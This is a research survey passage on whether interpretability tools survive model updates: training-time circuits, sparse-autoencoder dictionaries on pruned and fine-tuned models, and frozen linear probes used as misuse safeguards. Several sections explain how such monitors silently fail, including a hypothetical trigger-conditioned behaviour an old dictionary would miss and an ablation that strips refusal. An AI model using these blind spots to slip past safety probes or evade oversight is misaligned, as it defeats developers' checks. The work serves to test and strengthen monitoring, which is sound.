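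Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations for the fall in some heads' induction scores. The first is that induction is a stepping stone that the model abandons for something better. The second is that the heads still perform induction but also do other work, which lowers their scores. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does great damage. They did not test this idea by removing induction heads during training, and it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

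Some of the disagreement with the 2022 claim is about how to measure in-context learning. The earlier work used how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, though the gap narrows with scale. A team testing whether a finding has survived has to keep the original measure, or it may mistake a change of definition for a change in the model.

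### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning can disappear with longer training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported that small transformers learned to use examples in the prompt but later relied on memorised answers instead, while their training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments had stopped too soon to show this.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) worked out what happens inside such a model in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Each input showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character to label, which always matched one of the first two. The model could find the matching character and copy its label. It could also rely on the link between character and label it had learned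 in training, and use the prompt only to narrow the choice to two labels.

Copying the label from the prompt and remembering it from training both give the right answer on ordinary training data, so accuracy on that data can't show which strategy a model uses. The team swapped the two labels in the prompt, so that a model that copies would give the swapped label and a model that remembers would give the original one. Copying dominated at first. The two strategies coexisted between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and remembering dominated after that.

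The second-layer heads, which are the induction heads proper, survived this change. When the team put these heads' final weights into earlier checkpoints, the model behaved much as it had before, at every point after the heads formed. The change came from the first-layer heads, which switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Freezing the first layer at any checkpoint also froze the balance between the strategies.

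Here the induction heads lasted but the algorithm changed, the opposite of the result from Pythia. Someone who checked only for the old induction heads would have found them and missed the change in the algorithm.

It is less clear how often this happens in language models. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found a related decline in BERT models trained on natural text, using checkpoints from three seeds. The models' ability to infer an unfamiliar token's part of speech from context fell to chance fairly early in training, while a less demanding form of in-context learning faded much more slowly. But *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports one setting in which in-context learning weakened without vanishing, even after millions of steps, and another in which it did not fade.

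Whether in-context learning fades seems to depend heavily on the training data. When Singh and colleagues made the character in the prompt an exact copy of the one to be labelled, in-context learning persisted in both the small model and a 12-layer one. Induction heads can't fully explain the fading, because *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same fading in a one-layer transformer that never forms them.

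### Factual recall in OLMo

OLMo-7B, an open model trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens, had the longest training run among these studies. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced how it recalls facts such as the capital of Canada. They tested ten types of fact on 40 snapshots taken between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens, and on the final model. At each snapshot, they identified which components contributed to each token and sorted these components by how widely they contributed. The categories included general heads, which help with text of all kinds, and answer-specific heads, which contribute only to the answers to particular facts.

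The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads stayed fairly consistent with those in the final model, but answer-specific heads did not. The answer-specific sets in the last snapshot and the final model had an overlap of only 0.2. More than two-thirds of the training run lies between those two points, so this overlap doesn't show how fast the heads change.

The definition also makes this group look unstable, because a head leaves the answer-specific set as soon as it contributes often enough to a wider range of tokens, even if it still does what it did before. Hakimi and colleagues found the MLPs much more stable, but they note that they treated each MLP as a single unit and used a higher threshold for it, both of which favour that result. They traced contributions without removing components to test their effects, so the study is better evidence of which components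 take part in recall than of whether the method of recall changed.

### Following a mechanism through training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Position* (June 2026) that researchers should routinely study mechanisms throughout training. They want a science that lets researchers predict what a training run will produce, intervene when it goes wrong and eventually design runs that give the desired result. Barez and colleagues likewise list "Interpretability Across Time" among six orientations in the field.

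One of the paper's examples shows how studying a network's training can correct a finding. Researchers once hoped to understand image classifiers through neurons that respond to a single class. These neurons turned out to harm performance, and a later study explained them as leftovers from early training. Someone who analyzed only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of how it works.

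Biderman and colleagues also recommend describing mechanisms at a level that stays constant, because a claim about one numbered neuron may be true of only one model. The name-mover result supports this advice, but the fading of in-context learning complicates it, because there the individual heads stayed the same while the strategy changed. Researchers can't know in advance which level will last, so they need to track both levels.

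The paper sometimes interprets its evidence loosely. It cites Yin and Steinhardt for the claim that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise tasks in their weights. But that study found that models shift towards function-vector heads, which still learn the task from the prompt.

The paper answers the objection that developers under pressure to release models can't wait for a theory. It accepts that short-term fixes are often necessary and presents the study of training as a supplement to them. A developer could follow one circuit without a complete theory, but would need three things from the start of the training run.

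Tracking circuits through further training would need closely spaced checkpoints. The name mover in layer 4 kept its role for about 26 billion tokens, or roughly a dozen Pythia checkpoints. A developer that saved the weights every 50 billion tokens could have missed it. Analysing the checkpoints is also expensive, and Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models (6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters) out of their circuit search because of the cost.

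The tasks would have to stay the same across checkpoints, and they should include prompts that different strategies would answer differently, such as those with swapped labels. Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the change from copying to memory. Circuits extracted from early checkpoints that can't yet do a task mean little.

The developer would also need a rule for deciding when two circuits match, and should choose it before looking at the later checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues counted a head as a name mover if it scored above 10% on a copying test and removing it made the model worse at the task. They admit that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but applying the same ones to all checkpoints at least makes them comparable.

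The circuits described here come from models of at most 7 billion parameters. Nearly all the evidence comes from studying a single training run or comparing a model with adapted versions of itself, not from comparing successive commercial releases. If a developer trains the next generation from fresh weights, no series of checkpoints connects it to the previous one, so researchers can watch a similar circuit form but can't trace the original circuit into the new model.

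## Whether a feature dictionary still fits the next version

Researchers can reuse a feature dictionary more directly than a circuit. If the new model has the same width as the old one, they can feed its activations into the old dictionary and measure how well the dictionary reconstructs them.

### Two measures of fit

A dictionary has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder uses these to build a reconstruction x̂:

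f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned weights and offsets, and σ sets weak entries to zero. To test an old dictionary, researchers freeze all of these and run text through the new model. The first measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. A bad enough dictionary can score above 1. Explained variance is 1 − FVU.

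The second measure is added loss. Researchers replace x with x̂ in the middle of the model's computation, let the later layers run as usual, and see how much worse the model predicts text:

added loss = loss with x̂ in place of x − ordinary loss

The variance a dictionary leaves unexplained doesn't always predict how much it increases the model's loss. *Gemma Scope* found that dictionaries for the residual stream left about as much variance unexplained as those for attention and MLP outputs, but increased loss more. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that all later layers depend on the residual stream, so even small errors there have large effects. Both measures also need a baseline, ideally the scores of a dictionary trained on the new model itself.

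### Pruned models

Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied the developer's official dictionaries to pruned versions of two Gemma models. They compared magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, with Wanda, which also accounts for how active each weight's input usually is. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts text.

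| Model | Method, with half the weights removed | FVU, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 0.011 → 0.024 | 64 → 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude | 0.011 → 0.077 | 64 → over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 0.267 → 0.373 | 410 → 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude | 0.267 → 0.533 | 410 → 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that the old dictionaries remain usable after Wanda pruning of up to half the weights. That seems too generous for Gemma 3. The dictionary still explains 97.6% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, but the model's perplexity is 34,020, so it can hardly predict text.

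Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, made the more useful comparison with a retrained dictionary. They removed half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with the pruning method Wanda, then trained new dictionaries on the pruned models. The original dictionaries performed only slightly worse than the new ones, so retraining gained little.

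### From base model to assistant

Post-training changes what a model does and usually what text it processes. For the 2024 Gemma Scope release, the team trained some dictionaries on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and compared them with dictionaries trained on the base model. On 1,024 answers written by the tuned model, the base model's dictionaries added almost as little loss as the tuned model's, but they left more variance unexplained.

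In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues separated the effect of new weights from that of new text. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Switching from ordinary text to chat data, with the base model unchanged, raised FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added only another 2–3%. Most of the decline in fit therefore came from the text, and a team that tests an old dictionary only on new conversations could easily blame the model update. The fit of the Qwen dictionaries hardly declined, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations.

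Base dictionaries also transfer well in a diffusion model, except at the deepest layer tested. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained matching dictionaries on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, then inserted both kinds into the tuned model at six layers. The two kinds performed almost identically from layer 1 to layer 23. At layer 27, the base dictionary increased loss much more than the tuned one, especially when the model was responding to instructions. Testing only at a middle layer, as is usual, would not have revealed this difference.

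Two details make these scores hard to compare with those for Gemma. Wang and colleagues calculate explained variance by dividing the error by the mean of ‖x‖² instead of the mean of ‖x − x̄‖², which gives a higher score whenever the average activation is not zero. Also, inserting a dictionary into Dream's early layers can lower the loss, so low added loss there doesn't imply an accurate reconstruction.

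### Other fine-tunes

A 2024 course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, shows how much a dictionary's fit after fine-tuning can depend on the model. It tested one dictionary on a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics and another on a version of first-generation Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code.

| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
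|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between old and new activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Explained variance, before → after | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Added loss, before → after | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |

On the Gemma fine-tune, the old dictionary's error was about 11 times that of always guessing the average activation. This model had been instruction-tuned before the Python training, and earlier researchers had found that the instruction tuning alone changed its weights unusually much and made base dictionaries fail. The cosine similarity between old and new activations is easy to compute and gave an early warning here, but two models are too few to set a threshold.

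### Good reconstruction and preserved meaning

People use a dictionary for its labels. A person, or more often another language model, writes each label, such as "legal disclaimers", after reading text that activates the entry. Neither FVU nor added loss measures whether the labels are still accurate.

The same project therefore ran the same text through each pair of old and new models and correlated each entry's strength in one with its strength in the other. In Mistral the average correlation was 0.96, so most entries still responded to much the same text. In Gemma it was 0.39, but about a tenth of the entries sampled scored above 0.8. Some labels may remain accurate even in a dictionary that has failed overall, though the project could not rule out that these high scores were noise.

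A matching activation pattern doesn't show what an entry does to the model's output. Borobia and colleagues compared entries that had a close match in a dictionary for the pruned model with entries that had none. Removing either kind of entry changed the output by nearly the same amount, with differences of at most 1.2%. So an entry's direction can survive an update without being especially important to the model, and researchers have to test its effect separately.

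Relabelling the entries doesn't establish whether the dictionary fits the new model either. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 model with random weights. Automatic labelling still produced descriptions that predicted well when entries would activate. A convincing label may therefore describe a pattern in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

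### A new behaviour without an entry

An old dictionary could explain 98% of the variance in a new model and still have no feature for the one behaviour that post-training added, because variance explained is an average over all tokens.

Suppose the new version has learned to act differently when a rare trigger appears, and represents the trigger along a direction the old version didn't use. The direction is active on one token in 1,000, where it accounts for half of the activation's squared distance from the average. If that squared distance is about the same as on other tokens, the direction contributes 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.05%, of the total variance. The dictionary leaves 2% unexplained, 40 times as much, so it could miss the direction completely with almost no effect on its score.

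Added loss has the same weakness. If leaving out the direction raised the loss by 3 on the affected tokens, the average would rise by only 0.003, far less than the 0.15 that the Mistral dictionary added even on the model it was made for.

If researchers know what the new behaviour is, they can measure FVU on the relevant tokens alone, which in this example would give around 0.5 instead of 0.02. They can also replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction while the model is showing the behaviour. If the behaviour stops, the dictionary has left out something the behaviour depends on. If it continues, the old entries may carry the information jointly, with no single label that describes it. For an unknown behaviour, the best researchers can do may be to look for a common pattern among the tokens with the largest errors.

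Refusal is a real case of a behaviour spread across old entries. Galichin and colleagues took a dictionary trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model and looked for entries that, in the chat model, were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The top entry had a cosine of only 0.10 with the chat model's refusal direction. The best combination of the top 64 reached 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. (Sixty-four random directions in a space of this size would account for less than 3% on average.)

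The partial match was enough to affect refusal. Removing the combined direction from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from about 100% to 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding the combined direction made the model refuse harmless prompts about half the time. The old dictionary was still useful for studying refusal, but someone who searched it for a single refusal entry would probably have concluded that it contained nothing about refusal.

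### Does fine-tuning mostly reweight old features?

Gemma Scope suggests why base dictionaries did better on added loss than on fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Fine-tuning might mostly "re-weight" features the base model already had, and add some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. The base dictionaries would lack those new features, which would raise FVU without adding much loss.

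One way to test this is to run the same text through both models with the old dictionary frozen. *From Weights to Features* (2026), which proposes a method for teaching a model new tasks in sequence, defines a suitable measure for each entry i:

mean drift of entry i = average over tokens of |f_i(new model) − f_i(old model)|

If fine-tuning only reweights existing features, some entries should drift a lot while the reconstruction error barely rises. If it adds features, the same directions should keep recurring in the error on chat text. Researchers could then train a few extra entries on the error alone to see how many they need and how much of the added loss these entries remove. They can also train one dictionary on both models at once. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses this crosscoder approach, which a later section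 covers.

Galichin and colleagues tested the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate and doesn't create new ones. They looked at the tokens where the base and chat activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. On these tokens, the two models shared between 10% and 50% of their active dictionary entries. The old dictionary's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. They take these results as confirming the hypothesis.

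The evidence supports the claim about reweighting better than the claim that nothing is new. An error 0.3 to 0.7 times as large as the difference between the models could contain many new features. The low overlap is also hard to interpret, because these dictionaries keep only the 100 strongest entries for each token, and a small change in the activation can push an entry below the cut-off. Measuring the overlap on tokens where the models barely differ would show how often this happens.

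The refusal experiment is stronger evidence because it involved an intervention, but the old entries rebuild only a quarter of the refusal direction. An old dictionary probably describes most of what a fine-tuned model does with ordinary text, but it is not reliable enough to rule out a new feature.

### Two dictionaries for the same model already disagree

Another way to look for change is to train a new dictionary on the new model and match its entries with the old ones. An unmatched entry doesn't by itself show that the update removed or added a feature, because two dictionaries trained on the *same* model also leave many entries unmatched.

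In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on identical data, changing only the random seed. They matched the entries one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. In Pythia-160M, dictionaries with about 32,000 entries shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 entries shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared entries had good descriptions, so they weren't just noise.

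Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model really uses. On this view, an entry's absence from the new dictionary may not be evidence of anything about the new model.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more encouraging results. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each entry reappeared, comparing only their decoder directions. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% in at most 5% of them. Removing stable entries damaged reconstruction and prediction much more than removing unstable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable entries to make up for their lower activity.

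Individual unstable entries rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, as if each training run had drawn different axes across it. Longer training reduced the share of unstable entries, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Researchers could therefore trust a claim of change more if it concerns a stable entry or a whole region than if it concerns a single unstable entry.

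Two dictionaries can also look more similar than they are because they share a random seed. Borobia and colleagues report that 67% of the entries for Gemma 3 1B survived Wanda pruning of 30% of the weights, while dictionaries with different seeds matched on less than 4% of entries. They treat the gap as proof that the entries really survived. But the dictionaries from before and after pruning shared a seed and so started from the same random directions, which may account for some of the matches. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

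The shared starting point might also explain the pruning study's most surprising result, that rare features survive best. After magnitude pruning of 30% of the weights, 76% of the least active fifth of entries survived, compared with 15% of the most active fifth. Training seldom adjusts entries that seldom activate, so the rare ones could have stayed close to where they started in both dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues, who varied the seed, found the reverse, with unstable entries active less than half as often as stable ones.

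As with circuits, researchers need to know how much the method's results vary on the same model, so a fair test would involve training several dictionaries on each model with different seeds. If two dictionaries for the old model share 42% of their entries, and one for the old model and one for the new model share 40%, there is almost no evidence that the update changed anything.

### Dictionaries during pretraining

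Matching is harder during pretraining because the model changes so much. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) trained a separate dictionary for a 1.8-billion-parameter model at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. It identifies every entry by its checkpoint and number. Entry 9 at the last checkpoint responds to text that defines a term, but entry 9 at step 100,000 may have nothing to do with definitions.

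Before researchers can say that a feature formed early or drifted later, they must decide which dictionary entries from different checkpoints are the same feature, and the result depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Suppose a feature's direction turns by 20 degrees between each checkpoint and the next, always the same way. Neighbouring checkpoints have a cosine of 0.94, so the feature is easy to match. After three steps the direction has turned 60 degrees and the cosine is 0.5, below the usual threshold of 0.7. Someone who compared only the first and last of these checkpoints would count the feature as lost, even though following it step by step would show that it had drifted.

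*Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied Pythia-160M's unembedding matrix, the weights that turn the final activation into a score for each possible next token, at different checkpoints in training. A dictionary trained on the final matrix fitted it well but failed on early checkpoints. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint fitted better, but they needed many more active entries, and the same entry number didn't refer to the same feature in each dictionary. A single dictionary trained across all the checkpoints fitted both early and late ones with consistent numbering, but it had far more parameters because it needed a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint. These results concern weights, and activations may behave differently, but they are a reason not to assume that a dictionary for a finished model can be used to study how its features formed.

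### The cost of refitting for each release

If the old dictionaries don't fit, training new ones takes a lot of computing power and storage. The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million entries, each trained on 4 billion to 16 billion tokens. The team used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (some 22 million gigabytes). That release covered one generation of models with at most 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind has since produced a second suite, Gemma Scope 2.

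Few teams need a dictionary for every layer, and they can often adapt an old one instead of training a new one from scratch. The 2024 course project cites earlier evidence that a little further training on the new model's activations can restore a dictionary that no longer fits. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary on a small model and mapped it to a larger one, which reduced the training needed for the larger model. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from entries that had recurred across many seeds. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones and were more stable, but the method requires training the source dictionaries first.

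New dictionaries also need new labels. If only 42% of entries recur when the random seed alone changes, more than half the old labels would have no matching entry in a dictionary trained from scratch, even if the model stayed the same. Paulo and Belrose checked each description against 100 passages that activated the entry and 100 that didn't. Checking 30 million entries this way would take 6 billion judgements by a language model.

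Starting the new dictionary's training from the old one keeps the numbering, so a team can begin with the old labels and recheck only the entries it relies on. However, an entry may keep its number and much of its direction but start responding to different text. Its old label would then look valid until someone checked it on the new model.

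## Whether a frozen probe still ranks and flags correctly

A probe is a much smaller instrument than a feature dictionary, and it has no labels to recheck. For an activation x, a linear probe computes a single score:

s = w · x + b

Here w contains a learned weight for each entry of x, and b is an offset. Many probes first rescale each entry using its average and spread on the original model. Developers already use such probes as safeguards. Shire and Kim note that Google's research on probes informed the misuse detectors in user-facing versions of Gemini.

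### Ranking and the operating point

A probe for harmful requests ranks well if harmful prompts usually score higher than harmless ones, which AUROC measures. But a safeguard also needs a threshold T, and it flags every prompt that scores T or more. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful ones. These two rates are the probe's operating point. A team typically picks the false-positive rate it can tolerate, such as 1%, and sets T to match.

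AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold T. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the prompts keep their order and AUROC doesn't change, but more harmless prompts may score above T. Varshney (2026) constructed such a case in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*. A uniform shift left AUROC unchanged at 0.804, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy.

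Varshney also weakened the signal relative to the noise. This lowered AUROC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. A team can distinguish a weaker signal from a shift in scores by running the same prompts through both the old and new models and fitting a line that predicts the new scores from the old ones. The slope is 1 if the scores have only shifted and lower if the signal has weakened.

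### Ranking after compression and fine-tuning

Duan ran the largest test of ranking. The probes detected four properties in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, both in their instruction-tuned versions:

- harmful requests
- personal information
- high-stakes situations, using synthetic examples
- requests a model should refuse, as opposed to harmless ones that merely sound alarming

Duan trained five probes for each property at each of six layers, froze them, and applied them after each of 12 updates. Five updates quantised the model and seven fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters. Three of the quantised versions didn't exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe. Before the full run, Duan decided to count a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

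| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Low-rank adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Low-rank adapter, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
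| Low-rank adapter on a 4-bit model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantisation did little harm to ranking, which fits other evidence that it changes activations only slightly. Across 16 models, *The Geometric Canary* (2026) found that 8-bit quantisation changed a standard measure of similarity between activations by 1.4% and 4-bit quantisation by 4.2%.

The fine-tuning counts include updates that are not independent. A merged adapter makes the same change to the model as an unmerged one, and the two produced almost exactly the same set of big drops, so each model has only four distinct adapters. Duan retrained the safety adapter with other random seeds and got similar results, so a single unlucky training run does not explain the original result.

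Whether a probe had a big drop depended nearly as much on the property it detected as on the update. Over all 12 updates, 57% of the privacy probes had a big drop, compared with 36% of those for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove personal information from text, so they may have changed the representation that the privacy probes read. Duan also suggests that a narrow property, such as the presence of a phone number, may lie along directions in which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning could displace these directions more easily.

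Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found similar drift during continued training. In all nine of its cases, a map fitted between the old and new activations restored the probe's performance (the next section covers such maps).

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the layer, the kind of update and the probe's original accuracy. The predictions were better than simple averages from past updates, even for a family of updates missing from the predictor's training data. For a model missing from that data, they were only slightly better, by less than the margin Duan had set in advance. The study covered only two models, so this is weak evidence either way, but predictions for unfamiliar models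 matter most for a new generation.

### Probes that transfer despite rotation

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much more favourable results. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model distilled by the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek did this distillation by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

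The training prompts came from XSTest, a public test set that pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones in similar words, such as killing a person and killing a Python process (a running program). Tsatsos always tested a probe on a type of prompt that was not in its training data. To measure how far each update moved the representation, Tsatsos computed the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones, before and after the update, and calculated the angle between the two directions.

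| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUROC of old probe on base model | AUROC of old probe on successor | AUROC of new probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
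| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probe's score never fell by more than 0.011, and in five of the eight cases it was higher on the successor than on the original model. A new probe would still have scored higher in every case, by 0.006 to 0.033. A team that compares the old probe only with its own past score would miss this gap.

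The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

It is less clear what these probes detect. On XSTest, they easily beat a classifier given only the prompt text, which scored 0.728. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the old probes again ranked about as well on the successors as on the base models, with changes from −0.015 to +0.053, but their lead over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. Part of the ranking ability that survived the updates therefore probably came from detecting alarming language.

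### How much a rotation costs

A linear probe can tolerate a large rotation if the two classes are far enough apart. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts form two round clouds in activation space. Their averages are D apart, and each cloud has the same spread σ in every direction. The separation, in units of the spread, is:

d′ = D / σ

Take one harmful and one harmless prompt at random. If the scores follow bell curves, the difference between these two scores has an average of D and a spread of σ√2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

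AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the line between the two averages rotates by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the distance the probe measures between them falls from D to D cos θ. The spread stays the same, so the separation falls from d′ to d′ cos θ.

For example, suppose the averages are 2 apart and the spread is 0.5. Then d′ is 4 and AUROC is Φ(2.83), or about 0.998. A 60° rotation halves d′ to 2, because cos 60° is 0.5. AUROC falls only to Φ(1.41), or about 0.92, and many people would still call that a good probe.

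The effect at a fixed threshold can be much worse, and it also depends on where the score distributions end up. In an example where the harmless scores average 0 at first, the probe flags 1% of them at a threshold of 1.16.

| | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.998 | 1% | 95% |
| After 60° rotation, harmless average stays in place | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
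| After 60° rotation, midpoint between the averages stays in place | 0.92 | 9% | 75% |

The probe has the same AUROC on both versions of the new model, but it misses most harmful prompts on one and flags nine times as many harmless prompts as intended on the other.

Real activations don't form round clouds, and on distilled models Tsatsos's probes did somewhat better than the formula predicts. On the distilled Llama model, a new probe scored 0.930. The formula predicts that a 35° rotation would reduce that to about 0.886, but the old probe scored 0.897. This may be because part of the rotation was into directions that the probe's weights ignore. On the instruction-tuned models, the scores did not differ consistently from the formula's predictions.

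### Why the two studies disagree

Duan saw big drops in nearly half the fine-tuned combinations, while Tsatsos saw none after distillation, which is a much heavier intervention than training a small adapter. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of property, since the two studies roughly agree where they measured nearly the same thing. Duan's refusal probes, like Tsatsos's probes, used XSTest's contrast between harmless and dangerous requests. They were the most stable of the four, and their AUROC fell by a median of only 0.005.

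But this doesn't explain why so many of Duan's probes for harmful requests failed. Shire and Kim trained probes on prompts from the same dataset, WildGuardMix, and found almost no change in ranking after post-training and version increments. When they fine-tuned Mistral-7B with low-rank adapters, the median fall was about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's adapters. They say they can't explain the difference.

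Differences in how the teams built their probes are a plausible cause. Duan used fixed layers, read only the last token's activation, and trained each probe on at most about 600 examples. Shire and Kim averaged activations over many tokens, picked the layer where the probe ranked best, and trained on 3,200 examples. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and also chose the best layer.

Shire and Kim have some evidence that these choices matter. At layers other than the best one, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106 after the same updates. For one OLMo 2 update, AUROC rose slightly when they used an average, but fell by 0.048 when they read the last position of the prompt instead. They also selected a new layer for that second run, so it doesn't isolate the effect of position. Still, Duan's results don't show that fine-tuning generally breaks probes, and Tsatsos's don't show that probes generally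 survive it.

### Why cosine similarity is weak evidence

A frozen probe still needs to be tested on the new model, even if a team has computed the direction in both models and reported the cosine between them. Varshney shows that this cosine means little on its own, because each direction is estimated from a limited number of prompts, and estimates from different prompts differ somewhat even in the same model.

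Let n be the number of prompts in each class and d the model's width. Let ρ be the distance between the class averages, divided by the typical spread of a single entry of the activation. If a researcher splits the prompts into halves and estimates the direction from each half, the expected cosine between the two estimates is about:

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ² / d

Varshney measured ρ values from 33 to 61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, depending on the layer. With 256 prompts per class, two estimates of the refusal direction in the same model would have an agreement of only 0.978 to 0.994.

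An earlier study reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B before and after quantisation. Varshney estimates that two refusal directions computed from the unchanged model would have a cosine of 0.958 or 0.984 with 100 prompts per class, depending on how ρ grows with width, and 0.996 or 0.998 with 1,024 prompts. The earlier study didn't give its number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether 0.996 is higher or lower than sampling noise alone would produce.

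The comparison is not quite fair, because studies of this kind usually run the same prompts through both models, so much of the sampling error cancels. Varshney allows for this by counting a direction as moved only if its cosine falls clearly below the agreement between halves in the quantised model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8-bit quantisation gave a cosine of 0.9999, with no detectable movement. At 4 bits the cosine was 0.965, against an average of 0.980 between halves with a spread of 0.005, so the direction had moved.

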